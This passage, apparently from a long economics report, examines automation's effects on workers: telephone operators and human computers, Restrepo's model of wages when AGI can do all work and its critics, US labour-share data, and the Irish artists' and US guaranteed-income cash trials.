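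Because turnover was high, companies had fewer operators to dismiss. If 40% of operators leave each year and a company stops hiring permanent staff two years before the change, only 36% of the original workforce remains. The women who remain are likely to be those who wanted a career. Mathematicians and translators train for many years and often stay for life, so in this respect they are more like the operators over 25 than the teenage operators.

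### Jobs for the next generation

Girls who grew up in a city with dial telephones could no longer expect to become operators. The change eliminated operator jobs equal in number to 0.66% of the city's young women, yet Feigenbaum and Gross found almost no change in the share of young women who had a job. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9, so young women's employment could have fallen by as much as operator employment did.

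The evidence on which jobs they took is clearer. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Some shares had to rise as the operators' share fell, but if would-be operators had spread evenly across existing jobs, restaurants would have gained less than 0.1 points. Women in their early twenties often got secretarial work that paid about as well as being an operator. Teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, which paid less.

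Feigenbaum and Gross think the new secretarial jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The jobs were mostly in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. Cheaper calls did not create the jobs. Companies often raised their rates when they introduced dials, and Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. This makes the dial a good example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation, at least for customers.

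The next generation of young women did well only where other employers were ready to hire them. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the change. Fewer also found work in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men.

### Why AT&T took so long

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and redirected his calls. AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found it no better than its operators. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978.

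*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the first 30 years of delay partly to how much else depended on the operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing and helped callers who didn't know a number. Without them, AT&T needed new telephones, directories, accounting methods and maintenance staff, and sometimes new buildings. Regulators had to approve new prices, and customers had to learn to dial. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, which a dial with only digits could not handle, so AT&T printed letters next to the digits.

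Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why such links can stop a company from using a machine that works. In the model, automating one central task saves α/2 on every activity that depends on it, but the company loses β on each activity when machines and manual methods have to work together. Automating the central task alone therefore cuts running costs only if α/2 is greater than β. Otherwise the company can wait for a better machine or automate all the activities together. Automating everything saves α on each activity and avoids the loss of β, but the company has to pay for many more machines.

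AT&T had solved most of these problems by 1919, so they explain less of the delay over the next six decades. That delay was mainly because machines saved much more money in large cities than in small towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q−1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. If savings rise with the number of possible connections, a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much. By 1940, at least some exchanges were automatic in 98% of the 50 largest cities, but in only 7% of cities outside the largest 500. The Depression and a wartime copper shortage caused further delays.

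The long delay was not unique to AT&T or to American regulation. Britain, where the state ran the telephones, took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and competition might have made it automate faster or slower.

### When a computer was a person

Human computers worked in navigation, accounting, engineering and science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026). Astronomers used them to predict the return of Halley's comet in the eighteenth century, and by the late nineteenth century observatories were hiring women for the work. In large offices, people with some mathematical training broke each calculation into small steps and gave these to other workers. Most of the workers were high-school graduates who needed a job, according to a Mathematical Association of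 America review. The Mathematical Tables Project, an American job-creation scheme, still employed more than 300 human computers in 1940, half of them using pencil and paper, The Christian Science Monitor reports.

Wartime work often required more mathematics. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) describes about 200 women who calculated the paths of shells and rockets for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. One path could take from 20 minutes to several days, depending on the method. Many of the women had degrees, but the Army classified the job as "subprofessional". According to a 1942 memo at NACA, the aeronautics agency that became NASA in 1958, women calculated faster and more accurately than the engineers, who felt that such work wasted their training.

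Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to do the Army's calculations faster. The public first saw it in February 1946. The New York Times reported that it had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would take a trained man several weeks. Light points out that this did not include the time women spent setting up the problem.

The job then disappeared over about two decades. IBM began selling its 701 computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all large calculations. Some specialists were already calling the people "operators" in 1945 to distinguish them from the machines, but *Communications of the ACM* dates the general change in English to the 1950s. Grier's *When Computers Were Human* describes how these workers lost both their jobs and their job title to machines. People still did some calculations after good machines were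 available. In 1962 the astronaut John Glenn asked Katherine Johnson, a NASA mathematician, to check by hand the electronic computer's figures for his flight.

Human computing probably disappeared faster than manual telephone switching because it was easier to separate from the work around it. An engineer sent a problem to the computing office and got back a table of numbers. The engineer could use a table produced by a machine in the same way, and no customers had to change their habits.

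### Who became a programmer

In 1945 the Army chose six women from the computing staff in Philadelphia to program ENIAC. The staff had about 80 women and three men, so fewer than one in ten became programmers at first, although others joined later.

Accounts of the selection differ. Herman Goldstine, an Army officer who helped lead the project, told Light that he had chosen six of the best computers. Lila Todd, a supervisor, recalled in Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC* that each of the eight supervisors had to name someone they could spare from urgent work, and that the supervisors themselves could not apply. If Todd was right, being indispensable at the old job could keep a woman out of the new one. Todd did not get to work on ENIAC until 1951, but then stayed in programming until she retired in 1979.

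Other women left computing. Ruth Rauschenberger calculated bombing tables until 1950, then stopped working to raise a family. According to Fritz, all six of the original programmers left ENIAC to get married.

The women were also offered programming because managers thought it would be easy. Abbate (2012), a historian of computing, found that project leaders in Britain and the United States underestimated how much skill it needed. ENIAC had no manual, so the six worked out how to program it from wiring diagrams. They came to know it well enough to trace a fault almost to a single vacuum tube. By the time programming had gained higher status, it had become mostly men's work. A very large occupation grew out of human computing, but much of the benefit went to people who had never been human computers.

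Historians know far more about the women who became programmers than about the clerks whose offices closed. Nobody has traced human computers through the census as Feigenbaum and Gross traced telephone operators, so the programmers' better-known careers probably make the transition look easier than it was.

### Will AI spread faster?

*To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, an article from the American think tank AEI, uses the switchboard to argue that AI will spread only as fast as companies can fit it into their work. There is good reason to expect AI to spread faster than the dial did. A company can start using it without replacing wires or waiting for a new building. Small customers can also rent the same models as large ones, so cost is a much lower barrier for them than it was for small towns waiting for the dial.

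AT&T took 11 years to convert its first 32% of telephones to dial, whereas AI-assisted code in the United States reached nearly that share within about two years of ChatGPT's release. This comparison exaggerates how fast AI replaces human work, because converting a telephone to dial removed the operator from all its local calls, while a programmer who uses AI may still have plenty to do.

Adopting AI may also require fewer other changes. Callers had to learn to dial, but an AI system can take spoken instructions and use documents and software designed for people. In the terms of the AT&T model, AI may have a smaller β. In the last revision of their paper, in 2023, Feigenbaum and Gross suggested that the difficulty of redesigning organisations might help explain why AI had not yet automated much work. Part of the reason was that the models were not yet good enough.

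But better models cannot remove every obstacle. A hospital still needs a doctor to sign a report if its insurer requires it, and a court still needs a certified interpreter. Companies also have to decide who checks the AI's work and who pays when it is wrong. These decisions could take years, even if the software is quick to install.

Automation will therefore probably happen much faster in some jobs than in others. Freelance articles, translations and stock images resemble the tables that human computers produced, because a client can use a machine to produce the finished piece without changing much else. Radiologists are more like telephone operators, since many other parts of a hospital depend on what they do. Even if an occupation changes slowly nationwide, individual workplaces may change suddenly, which could hurt the people who work there.

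Slower change would give more people time to retire or choose another career before a machine takes over their job. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that local operators lost their work more abruptly than most people whose jobs are now at risk, and that cities still adjusted fairly quickly. But dial service affected a much smaller share of all jobs than AI could. Young women who could no longer become operators often became secretaries instead, but AI can do much of a secretary's work too.

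## Wages when computers can do all work: Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who built the task framework with Acemoglu, models what would happen to wages if computers could do every job. In the model, people still earn wages, but almost all income eventually goes to the owners of the computers. The model describes the very long run and does not predict when this would happen.

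### Two premises and one equation

The first premise is that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. Some kinds may take an enormous amount of compute, but the amount is always finite. For physical work, the computers control machines, and "compute" then includes the energy this takes. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up even for the lack of a therapist's human touch, since a system might have complete information about the patient, work without fatigue and be available at any hour. Employers don't have to automate everything they can, because some work may take more compute than it is worth.

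The second premise is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers together could do 10^15 operations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and about 10^21 by 2023. A human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18. Total computing capacity might one day reach 10^54, which is finite but far above today's level.

For each kind of work, the model has one equation:

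X = L + Q/α

- **X** is the total amount of this work.
- **L** is the amount that people do, counting one person's work as one unit.
- **Q** is the compute that employers assign to it.
- **α** (alpha) is the compute it takes to match one person. Until someone works out how to automate the work, α is infinite and Q/α is zero.

Suppose 100 people translate contracts, α is 10^16 operations a second, and employers assign 3 × 10^18 operations a second to the job. The computers do the work of 300 people, so X is 100 + 300 = 400. The plus sign means that people and computers are substitutes within each kind of work, though different kinds of work can be complements.

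### Which work computers take over

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless that work also grows without limit or becomes infinitely valuable. This definition is stricter than the everyday one. The last 20 days of the hundred-day project hold that project back, but they are a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense only if the whole economy can't grow forever without such work. Work is supplementary if people value it but its amount can stay fixed, and its price limited, while everything else grows.

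Producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping a country secure are probably bottlenecks. Restrepo's examples of work that may be supplementary include literature, crafts, design, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics. He offers these only as illustrations, since the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on what people will want.

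In the long run, computers take on all bottleneck work. Suppose people alone kept doing one such job. Total output would still grow without limit, because the economy could always spread its growing compute across every kind of work. But the number of people is limited, so the amount of this work done would stop growing. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of doing a little more of it would then rise without limit. Since α is finite, employers would eventually gain by assigning compute to it. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to justify using compute, so people alone may continue to do some of it.

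### Bread, wine and comparative advantage

This result seems to contradict the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which many people take to mean that humans and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively best. Restrepo's slides for a talk, *We Wont Be Missed*, use bread and wine to explain why there is no contradiction. The numbers below are invented to make the argument easier to follow.

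Suppose a meal is one loaf and one bottle of wine. In a day, a person can make one loaf or one bottle, and a machine can make ten loaves or one bottle. With no machines, 100 people make 50 meals a day. With ten machines, the machines make 100 loaves and the people make 100 bottles, so there are 100 meals.

If 1,000 machines all made bread, they would produce 10,000 loaves, but the people would still make only 100 bottles of wine, enough for 100 meals. Putting 100 machines on bread and 900 on wine would produce 1,000 loaves and, with the people's 100 bottles, 1,000 bottles, enough for 1,000 meals. Comparative advantage still determines what the people do, since they all make wine, but the machines now do both jobs. This is consistent with Ricardo, whose example with two countries and two goods requires only one country to specialise. A very large country may produce both goods and set their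 relative price.

### What sets the wage

In the economy with 1,000 machines, a meal takes 1.1 machine-days, a tenth for the loaf and one for the bottle, so a machine-day is worth about 0.91 of a meal. A person who makes one bottle a day saves one machine-day. Employers won't pay that person more than 0.91 of a meal a day, because using a machine would be cheaper. If the wage were lower, other employers would offer more, since each person they hired would free a machine for other work.

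In Restrepo's general formula, the wage is also the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute needed to replace the worker. If someone can do several kinds of work, the kind that would take the most compute sets their wage, because they save the most compute by doing it. A person who could only do sums would earn almost nothing, because a computer needs just one operation per sum. Wages never fall to zero, though, because compute used to replace a person can't be used for anything else.

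People in supplementary jobs that employers haven't automated earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If their pay rose above that cost, employers would automate their jobs too. These jobs may therefore be secure, but their pay can't keep rising with the economy.

### Why labour's share shrinks

With 10,000 machines, the bread-and-wine economy makes about 9,200 meals a day, but the wage is still 0.91. Labour's share of income falls from 9% to 1% only because total income has grown.

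In general, labour's share of income can't exceed the workers' compute-equivalent divided by the sum of that amount and all machine compute. If 5 billion workers each count as 10^16 operations a second, their total is 5 × 10^25. When machine compute reaches 5 × 10^27 operations a second, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. Starting from 10^21, machine compute would have to double about 22 times to reach that level.

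The result depends heavily on the compute estimate for one person. At 10^18 operations a second, the top of the range for a brain, the limit would still be 50% at the same level of machine compute, and would not fall to 1% until machine compute reached 5 × 10^29 operations a second. Brain estimates are only a rough stand-in for α, since a program may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job.

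Labor's share of income approaches zero in the model, but Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what they used to. If this raised total output, a competitive market would already have moved them, so they must be producing at least as much where they are. The proof applies only to total wages, so some workers could still earn less than they would have without AI. Most income would go to the owners of compute, so Restrepo suggests sharing it through a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.

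### When computers also do the science

Restrepo then adds research to the model by assuming that technology advances through scientific work, that each advance makes the next harder to find, and that all scientific work is a bottleneck. Today the number of researchers limits how fast technology can advance. Once computers can do all scientific work, total research effort equals the compute assigned to research plus the compute it would take to do the scientists' work. If matching one scientist takes 10^16 operations a second, ten million scientists would add the equivalent of 10^23. When research compute reached 10^25 operations a second, they would be doing about 1% of the work, and doubling their number would barely increase the total.

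Technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, a number that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Output grows at the sum of the growth rates of compute and technology. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, technology grows by 10% a year and output by 40%. Growth can stay fast even if the population shrinks, but it becomes explosive only if the growth of compute does.

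This version is better for workers than the basic model. Better technology makes everything more productive, including labour. By Restrepo's equations, wages in production would therefore also grow by 10% a year in this example, doubling about every seven years. Labour's share would still shrink towards zero, because output would grow four times as fast as wages.

Restrepo also calculates that a well-run economy would give science priority for compute early on, when there is most to gain. That could protect other workers for a while, because heavy demand from research would keep compute too expensive to use for their jobs.

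### Two ways to get there

How wages change during the transition depends on whether compute or capability is scarce. If compute is the limit, computers become able to do a job before there is enough compute to make automating it worthwhile. Employers then automate gradually, starting with the least demanding tasks. Pay in an occupation may dip while computers take over one of its tasks, but people have time to switch to other work, and total wages rise throughout.

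If only computers' capabilities limit automation, compute is plentiful and employers adopt each new system as soon as it works. Wages can then jump up or down, and they must fall when computers become able to do the last task that only a particular group of workers could do. Suppose the bread-and-wine economy has 1,000 machines, but none can make wine. Bread is practically free, so winemakers earn one meal a day. Once the machines can make wine, output immediately rises tenfold and the wage drops to 0.91 meals a day.

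In the meantime, people whose work computers can't yet do may earn a temporary premium. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this to the pay of construction workers on data-centre projects, who earn about 32% more than those on other projects. Mathematics in 2026 also looks more like this path. Proving an ordinary research theorem by computer became possible and cheap at almost the same time, so there was no long period when computers could do the work but cost more than mathematicians.

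### What the model implies for artists

If the arts are supplementary, artists may keep working, but their pay won't grow as fast as the economy. Their work could also still be automated, because people keep supplementary work only if replacing them would cost more than they earn. A stock illustration takes very little compute to generate, which puts a very low limit on the pay of an illustrator whose buyers don't care who made the image. A live performance would take much more compute to replace.

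The model treats a human premium as a higher α, because a computer would have to do more to satisfy the same audience. No amount of compute may be enough to replace a human athlete or singer if the audience wants to watch a person, but Restrepo argues in the slides that human performers still have to compete with AI entertainment. Even if everyone valued some art form without limit, it would support growing pay only for "a select few", which is roughly how professional chess already works.

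### Objections to the premises

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that AGI would necessarily benefit workers. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers today already use many machines. In the bread-and-wine economy, workers earn 0.91 of a meal under full automation. This is much more than the half a meal they earned with no machines, but less than the whole meal they earned when machines could make only bread. People deciding whether to welcome AGI would care more about the comparison with partial automation.

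Restrepo also assumes that employers pay workers what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI systems could become powerful enough to pay them less than that, and that workers might then need transfers to live on. The no-AI zone offers little protection against this, because workers need the freedom, land and materials to set one up.

Scarce materials are also a problem for the model. If output needs rare minerals as well as labour and compute, doubling labour and compute no longer doubles output. This slows growth and doesn't necessarily protect wages. In a simulation with slow automation, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that a scarce resource earns a tenth of all income. Wages peaked after about ten years and then fell, whereas without the scarce resource they kept rising. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy,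 and that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise. Workers who own no land or minerals could still lose, because the total can rise while wages fall.

Changing tastes could help workers more. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. If they increasingly wanted people to provide these services, human work could become a bottleneck that computers can't remove, and wages could grow with the economy. Some people may also value work for its own sake. Evidence on art buyers suggests that some people prefer things made by humans, but not that this preference is strong enough to support most of the population.

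Compute may also not grow as Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues point out that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can do the same work with less compute, and they have contributed far more than better chips to the progress of language models. But they too have theoretical limits. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, doubling compute would double its cost, and employers might find people cheaper for decades. AI has advanced a great deal since this response came out in October 2025, so the objection is now a better reason to expect a slow transition than to expect none.

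### Weak links that never disappear

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who estimated bottlenecks in research) expects people to remain essential for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so if computers did all of that work infinitely well, output would rise by only about 2%. The cognitive work people are now paid for makes up roughly a third of the economy. If computers did all of it infinitely well, output would rise by less than a fifth, assuming the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

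These figures hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In the long run, how income is split between workers and the owners of capital depends on whether any essential task always needs a person. If computers eventually do every task, the owners of capital get all the income, much as in Restrepo's model. But if just 3% of tasks always need a person, workers get almost all of it, because whatever machines make becomes nearly free and people spend nearly all their money on work that still needs a person. Jones and Tonetti suggest that running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night could remain human tasks for decades. In a third case, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income settles at about 36%.

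Restrepo's first premise rules out the second and third cases. His model is therefore a good guide to what follows if computers can do everything that matters, but it can't show that they will.

### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, concentrate on the transition. They rank tasks by how much compute each one takes and assume that computers work their way up the list. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages, while investment in machines makes people scarce again and raises them. The outcome depends on which is faster:

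| Scenario | What computers can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks more each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | Every task after five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then begin to recover around year nine |

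Wages can fall sharply before computers can do all work. In one example with a lot of capital, wages rise until computers can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%.

This result is compatible with Restrepo's, though it looks much worse. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages in the AGI scenarios end up about 64% below where they began, which is exactly what workers would earn with no automation at all. Restrepo proves only that wages will be at least that high, so Thompson and colleagues are right that it matters which economy we compare with.

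Korinek and Suh also find two ways wages could recover from the collapse or avoid it. If computers speed up research, better technology raises everyone's productivity, as in Restrepo's version with science. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", labour stays scarce and wages keep growing. Reserving jobs lowers output only slightly at first, but in their simulation the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

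### What the US labour share can tell us

The labour share in the United States was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The figure covers businesses outside farming, and the series began in 1947. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 53.7% for the first quarter and 63.9% for early 2000.

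Another measure, based on Commerce Department data, is employees' pay and benefits as a share of income in the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half of that income. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, so the difference between 52.8% and 49.6% is not a change from one quarter to the next.

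Most of the fall in labour's share of income happened before AI could do much work. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By the 2010s the share was already mostly between 54% and 57%, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but so may other things, such as inflation, which can reduce labour's share when prices rise faster than pay. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6%, but its buying power fell at a rate of 3.3% because prices rose faster, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

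Restrepo's model describes an economy where computers already do all the bottleneck work, so even a fall in the labour share caused entirely by AI would not confirm it. If the world's computers perform 10^21 operations a second and each person performs 10^16, the computers would match only 100,000 people. The labour share could rise for years and then collapse, or it could fall now and recover later, as wages do in Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation. Jones and Tonetti find that if automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth would look the same for the next 75 years whether capital's share was heading for 100%, zero or somewhere in between.

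Individual occupations could provide a better test much sooner. If Restrepo is right, once computers can do all of an occupation's work, its pay should follow the cost of the compute needed to replace a worker, and fall when better programs need less compute. The cuts in translators' rates for post-editing look a little like this, but they don't yet test the prediction properly, because clients still pay translators to catch the software's mistakes.

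## Two trials of unconditional cash: Irish artists and low-income Americans

Restrepo suggests a universal income as one way to share the wealth of an economy where computers do nearly all the work. Opponents often worry that recipients would stop working while others still needed their labour. Two large randomised trials, in Ireland and the United States, measured how people respond to a regular payment with no duty to work. Irish artists who received €325 a week spent more time on their art and earned less from other jobs. Low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month worked slightly less and used much of the extra time for leisure. Each payment went to a small group for three years, so neither was a universal basic income.

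### Ireland's payment to artists

The Irish scheme began in response to the pandemic. According to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme*, a taskforce on the recovery of the arts made a three-year pilot its first recommendation, and applications opened in April 2022. More than 8,000 applicants were eligible, and the government chose 2,000 at random, with the accounting firm EY checking the draw. The Government of Ireland's *27 artists today granted Basic Income for the Arts replacing declined offers* lists the scheme's aims, which included letting artists concentrate on their work without taking jobs in other sectors and keeping skilled people in the arts.

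The payment was about €16,900 a year. Researchers also followed a control group of artists who did not receive it. Michaele Cutaya of the artists' union Praxis says in Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* (2025) that the control group "basically represents the sector", so the difference between the groups is a good measure of the payment's effect.

After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative practice than the control group, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. They also invested more money in it, found it easier to make ends meet and reported less anxiety. A later analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics found that recipients' monthly income from the arts rose by over €500 on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280. They received €100 a month less in social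 welfare payments, a small part of the €1,408 a month the state was paying them.

If the 11-hour and €500 figures are both right, artists earned only about €10 for each extra hour they spent on their art. The payment seems to have let them do more of a kind of work that pays badly.

### How the scheme came to return €1.39 per euro

Alma Economics also compared the scheme's costs and benefits. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* gives yearly figures in 2025 prices, which add up as follows:

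| | Total, 2021–2025 (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Cost of the scheme | 114.3 |
| Tax revenue | −35.7 |
| Savings on social welfare | −6.5 |
| Net cost | 72.0 |
| Gains in artists' wellbeing | 79.9 |
| Cultural value for audiences | 16.9 |
| Extra income from the arts | 21.8 |
| Lost income from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the change in income | 0.9 |
| Total benefits | 100.4 |

The government's headline result is that society received €1.39 in total benefits for every €1 of net cost. Wellbeing accounts for four-fifths of the benefits, and without it the return would be 28 cents. Because wellbeing has no market price, the result depends heavily on the euro value the analysts assigned to improvements in it.

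The wellbeing figure measures something real. It is the only line in the table that shows what the money was worth to the artists, because the table doesn't count the payment itself as a benefit to them. But most people who are short of money would probably feel better with an extra €325 a week, so the ratio is weak evidence that artists should get the money rather than, say, carers.

The other important assumption concerns tax. The extra earnings produced less than €1 million in tax, so most of the €35.7 million presumably came from tax on the payment itself or on what the artists bought with it. Tax on the payment reduces the scheme's cost. But tax on the artists' purchases isn't a gain, because taxpayers would have paid tax on their own purchases if they had kept the money. Measured against the full cost of €114.3 million, the benefits come to 88 cents per euro.

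The table also implies a gain in arts income of about €300 a month per artist, less than the headline figure of €500. By that measure, artists' total earnings from work hardly changed.

### The 2026 scheme and its critics

In 2026 the government approved a permanent successor to the pilot. It pays 2,000 artists the same €325 a week for three years, then reduces the payment over three months, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026). Artists can receive it for only three years out of every six. Pilot participants could apply, and payments were due to begin before the end of 2026.

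Applicants must supply three proofs that they are professional artists. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* says eligible applicants are not guaranteed the money, because the government expected more than 2,000 people to qualify. In the pilot, about three-quarters of eligible applicants got nothing.

Critics mostly object to this limit rather than to the lottery itself. In a letter to The Irish Times, the Irish branch of BIEN (2025), a network that promotes basic income, asked the government to keep paying the first 2,000 artists and to extend the payment to all arts workers throughout their careers. The National Campaign for the Arts welcomed the new scheme but wants it to cover everyone eligible. Paying 8,000 artists would cost about €135 million a year before tax, compared with €34 million for 2,000.

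A lottery spares officials from deciding whose art deserves support, and it creates a control group. But it gives an artist with a well-paid spouse the same chance as one who can't pay the rent. And because the payments last only three years, artists who gave up other jobs may have to look for work again.

### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The American trial is better evidence about how cash affects work, because it involved people in ordinary jobs and used employers' records as well as surveys. The research organisation OpenResearch studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago. Their household incomes were no more than three times the official poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The other 2,000, the control group, got $50 a month.

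The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. Most participants joined after a letter offered them "$50 or more" a month, so the prospect of $1,000 did not determine who signed up. Few dropped out, and 96% answered the last main survey.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects on work. The figures below come from the January 2026 revision. The last column shows 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

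| | Control group average | Effect of the cash | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share employed | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Hours per week, with partner | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| Yearly wages and salary | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Monthly spending | $4,169 | +$284 | +$188 to +$380 |

Vivalt and colleagues estimate that participants' yearly income, including self-employment and other income but not the payments, fell by about $1,800, or 5%. Household income fell by about $3,200, because partners cut their hours by roughly as much as participants did. The cash group received $11,400 a year more than the control group, so each extra dollar reduced other household income by about 28 cents.

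The fall in employment was 2.3 percentage points in surveys but 6.6 in employers' reports to the state. The 4.1 in the table combines the two. Employers' reports leave out most gig work and self-employment, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that participants had moved into such work.

The effects grew during the trial, then seemed to shrink near the end, when participants took more steps to find a job. In an earlier version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues report larger effects in Texas than in Illinois. Jobs were growing faster in Texas, so people there may have been more confident of finding another one. They also had fewer public benefits and a lower cost of living, but the trial can't separate these explanations.

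### What recipients did with the time and money

Phone diaries showed that participants used much of the time for leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills.

Participants did not find better jobs, though one hope for unconditional cash is that it will let people hold out for them. Average hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Participants did take longer to find work, with the average spell without a job lasting 8.6 months instead of 7.8. They were more likely to be looking for work, but over three months they applied for about 0.8 fewer jobs than the control group, which averaged 5.5. The difference in applications could be due to chance.

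The cash did not clearly lead people to retrain or start a business, as some had hoped. It had no significant effect on education overall. Participants in their twenties may have studied more, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. More participants had ideas for a business, but not significantly more started one. The payment may have helped relatives to study instead. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found that other members of the household were more likely to be in education or training, although their income fell by about $1,700 a year.

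Participants spent the money on many things, with the largest increases in housing, food and car expenses, according to *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). People tend to forget purchases when they answer surveys, so the true rise in spending was probably well above the measured $284 a month. Savings rose a little, but so did debt, and participants were no wealthier after three years.

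*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the payments brought large improvements in stress and food security, but these soon faded. Participants went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. The gain in happiness was also brief. A one-year trial would therefore have greatly overstated the payments' benefits to wellbeing.

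### Does cash always reduce work?

A German trial gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from spring 2021, using money from about 140,000 private donors, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients did not withdraw from the labour market or significantly reduce their hours. Their mental health and satisfaction with life improved. They saved over a third of the money, according to WU Vienna's *Empirical Research*, whereas the Americans saved almost none of theirs.

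The German trial was too small to contradict the American result. Its findings on work come from 107 recipients and a comparison group of 1,580. If working hours vary as much among Germans as they did among the Americans, a comparison of that size has a margin of error of nearly four hours a week. Adjusting for how much people worked beforehand would narrow the margin, but a cut of 1.3 hours would still be hard to detect. Although the trial is good evidence that people don't give up work in large numbers, its evidence that they don't cut their hours at all is weak.

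Many American cities have also tried such payments. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots. This simple average gives small, imprecise pilots as much weight as large ones, and only four of the pilots paid at least 500 people. Many pilots also paid less, or for a shorter time. Vivalt and colleagues cite a programme that paid new mothers $333 a month and had no detectable effect on whether they worked.

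The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, argues in its memo *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment, citing more than 40 pilots. Some of that evidence comes from pilots that were not randomised and from participants' own accounts, which can be badly misleading. In the OpenResearch trial, employment among people who got $1,000 a month rose from 58% beforehand to about 72% during the trial, but employment in the control group rose to 74% as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Without the control group, the recipients' gain would have looked like an effect of the cash.

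### A small price or a poor return

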